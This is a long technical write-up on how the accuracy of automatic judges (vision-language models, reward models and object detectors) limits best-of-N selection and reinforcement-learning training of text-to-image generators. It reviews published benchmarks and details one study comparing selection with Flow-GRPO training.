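The mathematics is different for best-of-N, because selection happens only once. If the judge gives each image a single verdict, random and systematic errors do equal harm. For a system that picks at random among the images that pass, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance that the chosen image is correct:

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

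Here a is the share of images that are correct and pass, and s is the share that pass, correct or not. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N images passes. In the sign example, a is 0.3 and s is 0.4.

| N | Delivers a correct sign | Delivers a faulty sign | No sign passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 4 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 16 | 75% | 25% | under 0.1% |

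Drawing more signs raises the chance of delivering a correct sign and the chance of delivering a faulty one by the same proportion. If a faulty sign does the developer more than three times as much harm as a correct one does good, delivering nothing would be better.

Prompts also differ in difficulty, which makes large N riskier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when false passes were penalized, drawing more programs soon brought diminishing and then negative returns. The easy tasks pass within the first few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a pass is more likely to be false. A formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) estimates the share of passes that are false. If a judge accepts 1% of wrong images, and only one image in 50 passes for a given prompt, close to half of those passes are false.

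For the same reason, developers should apply Iyengar's formula to each prompt separately and then average the results. A Llama model in that study solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Many systems pick the image with the highest score instead of any image that passes. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of a correct pick then approaches the share of correct images among those with the top score, which may be low. Suppose a judge gives 10 out of 10 to 4% of a generator's images, and half of these are correct. It gives 9 to another 30%, of which 80% are correct, and lower scores to the rest, which are nearly all wrong. A single image is correct 30% of the time. The highest-scoring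 of eight images is correct 69% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 64 only 52%, because with 64 candidates the pick is usually an image scored 10, and only half of those are correct.

The early gains in this invented case do not predict the later fall. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that results with few samples usually cannot predict results with many. In Iyengar's data, the outcome also varied with the task. Picking the answer with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers gave 86% to 93% on one mathematics test, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On a set of hard science questions, it gave about 43%, worse than using a single judge's verdict.

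Judging each image several times can remove random errors. If the judge's errors in the sign example were independent each time, taking the majority of three verdicts would cut the false-pass rate from 14.3% to 5.5% and raise the ceiling from 75% to 89%. Repeated judging would not help with a fault that the judge never detects. When Iyengar used nine verdicts per answer from a pool of eight language-model judges, success on the mathematics test changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On the science questions, where the judges shared fewer errors, success rose by up to 4.8 points.

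### Why the spread of scores matters

J describes a judge that only passes or fails images. A judge that gives scores can rank every image correctly and still train the generator slowly if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They define reward variance as the variance of a judge's scores across the outputs a model is likely to produce for a prompt. When this variance is low, each step of RL changes the model very little. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

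The main experiment used a high-quality reward model in place of human preferences and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several other judges. One judge ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. Another ranked just 66% of pairs correctly, with a variance of 0.63, yet it improved the language model significantly faster. Across all the judges, variance correlated with the true improvement after one pass through the data at 0.83, while accuracy on the model's own answers correlated with it at −0.28. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate judge built to have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

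A generator can therefore improve faster with a less accurate judge, but mainly at the start. With longer training, the gains from such judges levelled off sooner and could reverse. High variance also didn't help when the judge was simply wrong. One public reward model had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest rise in the scores it gave, but the answers didn't get better.

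Reward variance depends on the generator as well as the judge, and in these experiments the best judge differed between language models. An image judge might separate an older generator's pictures well because their faults are obvious, but give a 9 to nearly every picture from a newer one. Best-of-N is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks perfectly is always the best choice, however narrow its range of scores.

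Razin and colleagues' main experiments used a form of RL that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, which keeps the updates large but can make them mostly noise. Suppose the real differences between a group of images have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 points. After the division, only 10% of the variance in the advantages comes from real differences between the images. If those differences had a standard deviation of 1 point, 98% would.

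In image training, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this problem "illusory advantage" and says it causes generators to over-optimise meaningless score differences. In language models, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both quality and variety when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference when rewards had no noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) supports the usual practice of filtering out prompts whose scores barely vary, and also recommends judges that discriminate better. A narrow range of scores is harmful with or without the division, unless the judge's scores have very little noise.

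### J differs between skills and changes during training

The most important assumption behind "rate, not fate" is that J stays above 0 for every skill the generator is meant to learn. GRPO compares images made for the same prompt, so the judge's J on that prompt is what matters. Suppose half the training prompts test colours, where the judge has a J of 0.8, and half test hands, where it has a J of −0.1 because it prefers smooth, fused fingers. The average J is 0.35, but the theory predicts that colours will improve and hands will get worse.

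*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a similar problem that averages hid. Overall performance held up, but close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in certain tasks.

One picture can also be right in some ways and wrong in others, a difficulty that most programming problems lack. If the judge checks only the lettering, J for hands is about 0, and the hands change only as a side effect of training on the lettering.

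J can also fall while the judge stays the same. In the sign example, J drops from 0.86 to 0 after one round of filtering, because the only wrong signs left are the ones the judge cannot detect. Rad and colleagues allow J to change over time, but their equation then gives only the direction of learning at a given moment, so a positive J at the start doesn't guarantee that training will end at the right answer.

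Comparisons between models suggest this concern is realistic. Iyengar found that a fixed set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. However, they note that nobody has directly measured the same effect during RL.

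For judges that give scores, some of the decline may come from a badly set pass mark. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 reward models that Iyengar examined accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models. When Iyengar reset the mark so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger one. A developer who replaces the generator should therefore reset the pass mark and measure J again, skill by skill, on the new generator's images.

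## Testing a judge on text, fine detail and complex scenes

To measure J for each skill, a developer needs images from the generator that the judge will grade, and people to label them. A judge's published accuracy is a poor substitute because it usually pools many skills and is measured on images from other generators.

### Measuring J on the generator's own images

The generator draws several images for each prompt, using the same settings as in training. People label every image once for each skill, for example marking the spelling as correct but one hand as wrong. The judge then grades the same images using the instructions it will get in training. For each skill, the developer counts how many correct images and how many wrong images the judge passes.

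The counts below are invented. The generator drew eight images for each of 50 prompts, and the judge answered a separate yes-or-no question about each skill.

| Skill | Correct images | Passed | Wrong images | Passed | True pass rate | False pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 340 | 323 | 60 | 6 | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Spelling | 300 | 276 | 100 | 12 | 92% | 12% | 0.80 |
| Letter shapes | 240 | 228 | 160 | 144 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
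| Hands | 280 | 196 | 120 | 90 | 70% | 75% | −0.05 |

The judge is good at colours and spelling, but its verdicts on letter shapes and hands carry almost no information. Overall figures would hide this weakness, because across all four skills the judge is right 76% of the time and has a J of 0.31, which looks good enough for slow but steady learning.

The margin of error on J for hands is about ±0.09 with these counts, so the judge could be slightly useful or slightly harmful. The true margin is probably wider, because images for the same prompt tend to share faults. Measurement is harder with a strong generator because it produces few wrong images. Estimating a false pass rate to within ten percentage points can take about 100 wrong images, and if only 5% of the generator's images are wrong, people would have to label about 2,000 to find them. Harder prompts reduce the amount of labeling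 needed because the generator gets more of them wrong.

The developer should also test whether the judge can tell correct images from wrong ones for the same prompt. Suppose a judge passes every image for easy prompts, where 90% are correct, and fails every image for hard prompts, where 10% are correct. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, its true pass rate is 90%, its false pass rate is 10% and its J is 0.8. But all images for the same prompt get the same verdict, so the rewards within each group are equal and the generator learns nothing. J would be 0 if the developer computed it separately for each prompt that has both correct and wrong images, then averaged the results. For a judge that gives scores, the developer can instead count how often a correct image scores higher than a wrong one for the same prompt.

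The labels need care too. For its study of automatic evaluators, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators whether each image matched its prompt and, separately, whether the objects were well formed. The study needed only the first answer, and asked the second so that annotators wouldn't mark down a matching image for being ugly. Even so, all three annotators agreed on only 85% of the images, which is a good reason to have several people label each one. For lettering, the error types in *TextAlign* make a usable checklist. They include missing, extra and replaced words or characters, and characters that are correct but badly distorted.

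### Why the pairs should come from one generator

Many tests of judges compare images from different generators, which can make a judge look much better than it is. Suppose a new generator draws hands correctly 90% of the time and an old one 30% of the time, and the new one's images are always sharper. A judge that ignores hands and picks the sharper image will pick the image with correct hands in 95% of the pairs where only one image has them. If both images came from the new generator, the same judge would be right only about half the time. Training and best-of-N selection are like this second case, because all the images come from one generator.

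*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of images made from text prompts and 1,000 pairs for each of three other tasks, including image editing. People chose the better image in each pair, and the judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. The table gives the percentage of verdicts on the text-to-image pairs that matched people's choices, where guessing would score 50%.

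| Judge | Same generator | Different generators | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 79.7 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 73.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6 | 71.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1 | 71.0 | 64.1 |

Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model in the test, loses more than half of its lead over guessing when both images come from the same generator. Some of this drop may arise because images from one generator are closer in quality, but training depends on these same-generator comparisons.

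A pair score can be converted roughly into J. If a judge passes or fails each image independently and picks at random when both get the same verdict, it chooses the correct image over the wrong one with probability 0.5 + J/2. By that formula, 59.1% corresponds to a J of about 0.18 and 70.4% to about 0.41. These values are only a guide because annotators chose the image they preferred overall, not the one that was correct on a particular skill.

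People score above 90% on this benchmark, well ahead of every judge. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3% across all four tasks, and GPT-5 averaged 72.2%. Reward models did worse on the text-to-image pairs, where the recent HPSv3 scored 60.2% and the older ImageReward scored 54.0%.

The way Hu and colleagues chose the pairs probably exaggerates the gap between people and judges. They discarded pairs on which almost all of nine VLMs agreed, which removed many easy cases. They also discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed, which removed many that people find hard. The nine VLMs included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the filter may also have favoured Gemini 3 Pro slightly. The scores date from December 2025, and newer VLMs would probably do better.

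When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts from the same judge, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models they tested and not at all for Qwen3-VL. Voting should have removed many more errors if they were mostly random, so much of the remaining error seems to be systematic, the kind that limits a generator's final accuracy.

A judge can also rank generators well but be poor at choosing between two images. In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared automatic judges with people on images from 16 generators, including recent ones such as GPT-Image-2. The best judge of how well images matched their prompts was a VLM they had fine-tuned on expert reviews. Its ranking of the generators correlated at 0.91 with the human ranking. But when it chose between two images, people agreed with it only 71% of the time, even though the images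 came from different generators. Averaging scores over many prompts removes much of the error from a leaderboard, but a generator in training gets rewards for individual images.

Similar problems affected earlier evaluators. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* criticised automatic measures of prompt-following because their developers had validated them on images that were easy to tell apart. It proposed testing them on sets of images that share a prompt but contain increasing numbers of errors.

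### Reading words and inspecting letters

Judges do fairly well on text in images when the task is to check which words are there. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, 114 pairs of edited images came from instructions to add 10 to 50 words of text, for example to a poster. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 84.6% of its verdicts for these pairs, compared with 75.8% for general edits and 68.5% for edits that combined several images. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 77.6%, 65.8% and 64.9% in the same order. With only 114 pairs the figures are imprecise, but every judge did better on the text-heavy edits than on the general ones. This is probably because a missing or misspelled word is a clearer reason to prefer one image than the differences between open-ended edits.

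A judge that can read text may still give it too little weight. One prompt in the benchmark asked for a road sign with six destinations. FLUX 1.1 put words on the wrong sign, misspelled "museum" and garbled other text, so people preferred Imagen 4's version. GPT-4o called the signs similar and chose the FLUX image because its sky was more attractive.

Judges are much worse at noticing malformed letters. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.17 in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, even though scoring was lenient. The judge only had to estimate how many characters were malformed, not identify them, and if the true number was 10, an answer between 7 and 14 counted as right. Models read damaged letters as whole ones and skipped badly blurred or distorted text, so a sign with an unreadable extra line of text could get full marks.

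Liang and colleagues report the same problem with VLMs that read generated text, and they say it inflates accuracy scores. For three of their five text measures, they used the judge that Zhu and colleagues had trained on malformed lettering.

A lettering reward can look detailed and still contain little information about letter shapes. Of the eight yes-or-no indicators in *TextAlign*, only one covers distorted characters. The other seven check whether text is present and whether the words and characters are correct, so a VLM that never notices distortion can give distorted letters the full reward.

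Developers can test for this weakness by deliberately damaging correct lettering. To make training data, Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that deletes or swaps strokes in Chinese characters, or adds strokes from other characters. The same method could produce pairs of test images that differ by a single stroke, without human labelling. Developers would still need to test the judge on the generator's own images, since the generator's typical faults may look different.

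### Bodies and small defects

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) tested whether VLMs can recognise impossible anatomy. They rendered a 3D model of the human body in 50,000 poses, half with normal joint angles and half with abnormal ones. They then showed the VLMs one picture at a time and asked whether the body was anatomically correct. For comparison, they also asked simple questions about the relative position of two objects and about artistic style.

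| Percent correct | Anatomy | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.2 | 99 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 75.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 57.6 | 91.2 | 81.8 |

None of the general-purpose VLMs did meaningfully better than guessing on anatomy. Fine-tuning brought a small open model close to the human score on position and slightly above it on style, but helped little with anatomy. A common mistake was to call a normal but energetic pose, such as running or kicking a ball, impossible. A generator trained with such a judge might learn to draw people standing still.

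When Parthasarathy and colleagues asked the models for the joint angles first, the answers were reasonable, so the models could apparently detect the limbs. But their final verdicts were still right only 46% to 54% of the time. They seem to have trouble judging which combinations of angles are possible for a body. If so, a sharper image or a closer crop would not help much.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on lettering. The VLMs date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The pictures were plain renderings with bent joints, while image generators are better known for extra fingers and fused limbs. Even the human evaluator was wrong on more than a fifth of the pictures, so a developer who tests anatomy should collect several labels per image.

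The same study includes pairs of generated images, which people rated on several qualities. It measured how well VLMs agreed with these ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o, the best VLM on every quality, scored 0.23 on whether the requested objects were present, 0.15 on anatomy and 0.12 on visual artifacts. Only one person rated each pair, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between people. The order of the scores still suggests that VLMs are worse at judging small defects than at judging whether objects are present.

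Liang and colleagues found in June 2026 that open VLMs still could not reliably detect minor deformations. When asked to choose a winner without a reference image, the models sometimes gave inconsistent reasons or invented faults. When asked for scores, their ratings clustered, with a large share of images getting a 7 or an 8 out of 10. *DynEval* (2026), another evaluation method for generators, also describes existing automatic evaluators as often missing failures or scoring them inconsistently.

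### Counts, positions and crowded prompts

For complex scenes, the type of judge matters a great deal. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can identify what is in a picture. Each model scored one image against two prompts, and it passed if the correct prompt got the higher score. The wrong prompt might swap the colours of two objects or give a different number. The table shows accuracy in percent on three of these tests and on predicting ordinary human preferences between images, where guessing would score 50%.

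| Judge | Human preferences | Who does what to whom | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

ImageReward and HPSv2 could barely tell "above" from "below". HPSv3 did better, but it was made by training the VLM in the bottom row on human preferences, and that training made it worse at all three visual tests. Across the full set of tests, it scored 12.9 percentage points lower than the original VLM.

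Su and colleagues attribute the lost skill to the training data. In an ordinary preference pair, two images for the same prompt differ in style and polish as well as in correctness, so a model can often predict the human choice from style and polish alone. Gentler fine-tuning, such as updating fewer weights, preserved little of the skill, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones did not help either.

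Adding pairs with one image and two prompts to the training data worked better. Su and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter judge on data in which about a quarter of the pairs were of this kind. It scored 66.3% on human preferences, close to HPSv3, and kept much more of its visual skill. When it picked the best of 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, the selected images scored 78.1% on GenEval, compared with 75.7% for those picked by the next-best judge.

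A developer can use the same test on a generator's own images by having people write one true and one false description of each picture. A judge needs to pass this test, but passing isn't enough. Suppose a judge adds up to three points for attractiveness and one point for matching the text. With a single image, the attractiveness points are the same for both descriptions, so the judge always picks the true one. With two images for one prompt, it will often choose an attractive wrong image over a plain correct one.

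Small errors also accumulate when a prompt has many requirements. Suppose a judge checks each requirement separately and is right 95% of the time, with random errors. It passes 86% of fully correct images when there are three requirements, but only 60% when there are ten. In both cases, it passes an image with one wrong detail less than 5% of the time. J falls from 0.81 to 0.57, mostly because the judge rejects more correct images of complicated scenes.

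Asking the judge for a single verdict on the whole image avoids this accumulation, but Liang and colleagues warn that the judge may then overlook a local defect. They also found that an image can satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unnatural or illogical, so they report both a checklist score and an overall score.

*GenEval 2*, the benchmark that Kamath and colleagues built to replace GenEval, has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each. They ask a VLM one question per requirement and combine its confidence in the answers into a score. A randomly chosen correct image scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they asked one question about the whole prompt.

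These figures are high partly because the comparison includes images from different prompts. Generators usually succeed on short prompts and fail on long ones, so a judge that only counted the requirements in each prompt would also beat chance. The figures don't measure how often the VLM would pick the right image from a group made for one ten-part prompt, which is what matters for training.

### How GenEval fell behind

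A judge that passes these tests on images from today's generators may fail them on images from newer ones. GenEval is the best-documented case. Its original evaluator uses an object detector to find the objects, an image-text matching model to identify their colours and a program to compare their positions. In 2023, it agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where they were unanimous.

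Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight generators and more than 23,000 human annotations. The table shows the percentage of images that passed for five of the generators, from oldest to newest.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
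| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval could closely match people's total for the oldest generator and still misjudge individual images, because wrong passes and wrong rejections can cancel out. These errors were far from balanced for the newest generator, where GenEval rejected 24.6% of images and people rejected only 6.9%. At least 72% of GenEval's rejections must therefore have been mistakes, and its true pass rate, the share of correct images it passed, was at most 81%. The audit of rejected images in *EPIC* fits this well, although a model did the checking.

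The detector mistook a table drawn by Bagel, a 2025 model, for a bench because it learned from COCO photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. The program that compares positions can also reject an image of a suitcase under a table because the two objects overlap too much. A generator trained on GenEval's verdicts would probably learn to imitate COCO photographs and keep objects apart. It could still satisfy the prompts, but its images would lose variety unnecessarily.

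Replacing the detector with a VLM solves the problem only temporarily. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen's VLM, released between August 2024 and September 2025, by asking a single question about the whole prompt. Each version agreed well with people about images from generators released before it, but less well about images from later ones. Asking about each requirement separately reduced this decline, possibly because the answers to simpler questions depend less on the overall look of the image.

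### Where the generator is ahead

The strongest evidence that generators are ahead of their judges concerns the shapes of letters. Modern generators draw many well-formed words, and general-purpose VLMs miss most of the malformed ones. Generators are probably ahead on anatomy too, though the tests are older and less direct.

On relative positions, however, a VLM judge can probably still help improve a generator. According to Kamath and colleagues, Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but got their relative positions right only 60% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM from the same year, scored 97% on telling positions apart, though its test used simpler scenes. ImageReward and HPSv2 cannot help, because their judgments of position are no better than guessing, while the generator is right more often than not. HPSv3 judges positions better than those two but worse than the VLM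 it came from, so a developer who picks it over that VLM would gain accuracy on overall preferences and lose some on positions.

The gap is narrower for counting. The VLM that scored 97% on positions scored only 70.5% on one counting test with two options, and 85.9% on another with numbers up to ten. A judge may therefore be more accurate than the generator with three cups but less accurate with a large crowd, so the test prompts should cover the same range of numbers as the training prompts.

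Actions such as one animal chasing another are hard for generators too. The judge in *GenEval 2* was stricter than people about these actions, so it might not reward a generator that drew a convincing chase.

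## Selecting images with a weak judge compared with training on a narrow reward

A developer with an imperfect judge can use it to choose among finished images or to train the generator. Bhatnagar compared the two approaches on the same generator by asking how many images from the original generator the judge must choose from to match a single image from the RL-trained version. Because people also checked the results, the study gives unusually good evidence about what each approach gains and how much harm the judge's errors do.

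### The models and their roles

The base generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from 2024. The trained version comes from *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which adapted GRPO to generators that turn noise into a picture through a fixed series of steps. The method adds randomness to those steps during training so that the generator produces different results.

The reward for this training came from GenEval's original, detector-based evaluator. On counting prompts, the reward is

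1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For colours and positions, the generator gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position. The reward is narrow because the detector recognises only 80 kinds of object. Training on it raised the generator's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

InternVL3.5-8B, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, selected one of 16 base images. For each image, it answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the picture showed what the prompt described, and the image with the highest probability of a "yes" was selected.

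Two further judges served only to grade the results. The VLM grader, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The detector grader applied GenEval's rules with the same colour classifier as the reward but a different object detector. An image counted as correct only if both graders passed it.

The 398 test prompts did not appear in training, but all used GenEval's wording. Of the prompts, 258 described harder combinations of objects that the reward detector can recognise, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 described everyday objects that it cannot recognise, such as crowns and pretzels. Bhatnagar fixed the main comparison before generating any test images.

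### What selection gains and what the judge wastes

The table shows the percentage of prompts with an image that the two graders judged correct. The perfect picker is hypothetical and always chooses an image that both graders pass if the 16 include one.

| Image | All prompts | Known objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2 | 27.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 16 base images, reward as picker | – | 43.2 | – |
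| Best of 16 base images, VLM picker | 58.8 | 46.0 | 82.3 |
| Best of 16 base images, perfect picker | 75.6 | 67.0 | 91.4 |
| One RL image | 68.0 | 54.6 | 92.8 |
| Best of 16 RL images, VLM picker | 77.8 | 68.6 | 94.9 |

Selecting images with the VLM raises the base generator's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, roughly half the gain from a perfect selector. For about one prompt in six, the 16 images include a correct one but the VLM picks a wrong one. Generating more images hardly helps, since the best of 32 is correct for only 60.3% of prompts.

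Bhatnagar defines the exchange rate as the number of base images needed to match one RL image. The rate is 7.5 with a perfect picker and above 32, the largest number tested, with the VLM picker.

The graders scored the VLM's pick 9.3 points below a single RL image, but people found a smaller gap. In a first check, they accepted 70.4% of the selected images and 75.9% of the RL images, a gap of 5.5 points with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 10.3. A second check, on a new random draw of images, found a gap of 6.5 points. Two researchers made nearly all of these labels, and most images got only one label, but the two agreed on 130 of the 133 images they both labelled in the second check.

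A picker with 38 billion parameters narrowed the gap to 2.3 points in the second check, though this may be partly luck. When results were averaged over all possible draws of 16 images, the graders found its picks less than one point better than those of the 8B picker. They also rated the picks of a 14B model from the same family slightly above those of the 38B one, and the picks of models from two other families below those of the 8B one. Size alone therefore seems to improve a picker little when it scores images using a single question about the whole prompt.

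### Why a second VLM hides the first one's errors

The choice of grader could have reversed the result. The selected images were 9.6 points behind RL with the detector grader alone, but 2.0 points ahead with the VLM grader alone.

The VLM grader wrongly passed images more often when another VLM had selected them. Among images that people marked as wrong, it passed 34.7% of the selected ones and 18.8% of those from the RL-trained generator. In the second check, it passed 40.9% and 6.7%, respectively.

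Suppose all 16 images for a prompt are wrong, 15 with faults that any VLM would notice and one with a fault that VLMs tend to miss. A random choice would be that image one time in 16, but the picker chooses it almost every time. A second VLM that misses the same fault then passes it. A single image from the RL-trained generator, drawn without any selection, has no such bias. In one of Bhatnagar's examples, the VLM grader passed a selected image that showed a mouse lying in a bowl, but people rejected it.

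The picker and the VLM grader both build on a Qwen3 language model, but Idefics3-8B, a VLM from another family, also passed wrong selected images more often (32.2%) than wrong RL images (17.7%) in the first check. A 32-billion-parameter version of the original grader passed 33.1% and 14.6%, respectively. Raising the grader's pass mark made almost no difference. A developer who tests a VLM picker with another VLM will probably overestimate how well it works.

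The same bias affects a system that delivers an image only if its score is high enough. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, tested such systems with the generator FLUX and 16 candidates per prompt. When they set the pass mark using individual images, the error rate among delivered images was 0.310. Setting it using the images the whole system would deliver reduced the rate to 0.162, though the system presumably delivered fewer images.

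Bhatnagar's detector grader was biased in the opposite direction. It passed 89.7% of the correct RL images but only 78.9% of the correct selected ones, which made training look better than it was. Most of the difference came from prompts that mention colours. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Bhatnagar used a colour classifier trained elsewhere. RL may have taught the generator to draw colours that this kind of classifier recognises easily, but Bhatnagar did not test that. Since both kinds of grader were biased, people should check the images the system selects.

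### Where even a perfect picker falls short

The average gap between selection and training comes almost entirely from the 79 prompts that ask for a position, such as one object left of another. On these prompts, a single RL image was 36.7 and 39.2 points ahead of the VLM's pick in the two human checks. On the other 319 prompts, the selected images were ahead by 2.2 and 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

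To test whether the picker caused the gap, Bhatnagar had people look through base images one at a time until they found a correct one. For prompts without a position, three images were enough to match one RL image. For position prompts, people found a correct image among the first eight only 51.9% of the time, while one RL image was correct 92.4% of the time. A better judge therefore can't close the gap on position prompts at this sample size, because often none of the eight images is correct. The procedure probably favours the base generator slightly, since a person who sees eight images has more chances to accept a wrong one.

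The base generator failed on some prompts even with far more images. In up to 128 tries per prompt, the RL version solved 20 prompts that the base generator did not, and the base generator solved 3 that the RL version did not. Given 1,024 tries on those 20, the base generator solved 10. Eight of the 10 it still missed asked for both a relative position and unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

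Selection did better than RL training on prompts that asked for two kinds of object in stated numbers. In the first check, people accepted 36.7% of the selected images and 18.3% of the RL images. RL may have helped so little because each training prompt had asked for a stated number of only one kind of object.

### How a poor picker can train a good generator

On known objects, selecting images with the detector reward was slightly less accurate than selecting them with the VLM (43.2% against 46.0%). But the generator trained on the detector reward was correct 54.6% of the time with a single image, so a generator trained on a judge's reward can be more accurate than selection with that judge.

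This is probably because selection depends on the judge's scores for 16 images from one prompt, so a mistake in those scores directly affects which image is selected. Training combines verdicts from many prompts, so some errors cancel out, and what the generator learns from one prompt can help with others.

The reward's error rates fit the "rate, not fate" argument. In the first human check, the reward passed 61.8% of the correct selected images of known objects and 13.2% of the wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, is about 0.49. This is well above zero, but it pools different prompts, and J may be lower within each one.

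Training worked despite a software fault in the judge. Bhatnagar found that the reward code swapped the red and blue channels in the images it gave the detector. Scoring with the channels in the right order changes the base generator's GenEval result by 0.03 and the RL version's by only 0.002.

RL's 11-point lead over the images selected by the reward is probably too large, because the detector grader is biased towards RL images. For known objects, people compared the RL images only with those selected by the VLM. They put RL ahead by 5.8 and 7.0 points, whereas the two graders together put it ahead by 10.5 and 9.3 points, respectively.

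A high reward also doesn't guarantee that training went well. Liu and colleagues trained another version without the KL penalty. It too reached 0.95 on GenEval, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, whereas with the penalty it fell only to 4.01. On Bhatnagar's prompts, with the same random seeds, the version without the penalty was correct 58.1% of the time and the version with it 68.5%. The two runs may differ in other ways, such as length, but the reward didn't show that one was much worse.

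### Objects that the reward cannot recognise

The most direct sign that a generator can improve beyond what its judge can recognise is its accuracy on the 140 prompts with new objects, which rose from 67.1% to 92.8%. The reward detector cannot recognise a crown or a pretzel, so it could not have scored such pictures during training.

Liu and colleagues had reported a similar result. They trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, and the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. But their detector could recognise all 80 kinds, so the test shows only that the generator can apply its training to objects it hasn't practised, which is less than Bhatnagar's test shows.

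The gains differ a great deal between types of prompt. The table gives the percentage of single images that both graders passed.

| New-object prompts | Number | Base | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 23 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Two objects | 25 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| One object with a colour | 26 | 86.9 | 95.9 |
| Two objects, each with a colour | 21 | 37.9 | 75.3 |
| Counting | 26 | 48.1 | 91.8 |
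| Position | 19 | 22.0 | 92.4 |

The base generator could already draw the objects, and more than two thirds of the gain comes from counting and position. The detector can check both on objects it knows. It couldn't recognise a sunflower, but it could reward the generator for putting a cup to the right of a dog, and the generator then did the same with a crown and a sunflower. This result gives little reason to expect progress on a fault that the judge misses on every object, such as a missing stroke in a letter.

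RL mostly made the base generator's rare successes common, and did not have to create a new ability. With a perfect picker, the best of 16 base images was already correct for 91.4% of the new-object prompts. The RL version solved three of these prompts that the base generator missed in 128 tries, but the base generator solved all three when given 1,024 tries.

Part of the gain may come from the wording, since the new-object prompts use the same templates as the training prompts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PromptRL* by having a language model paraphrase GenEval's prompts. The Flow-GRPO generator's score fell from 0.92 to 0.81, while Stable Diffusion 3 without RL rose from 0.58 to 0.63. The trained generator's lead shrank from 0.34 to 0.18, so about half of it seems to depend on familiar phrasing, at least for the objects in GenEval.

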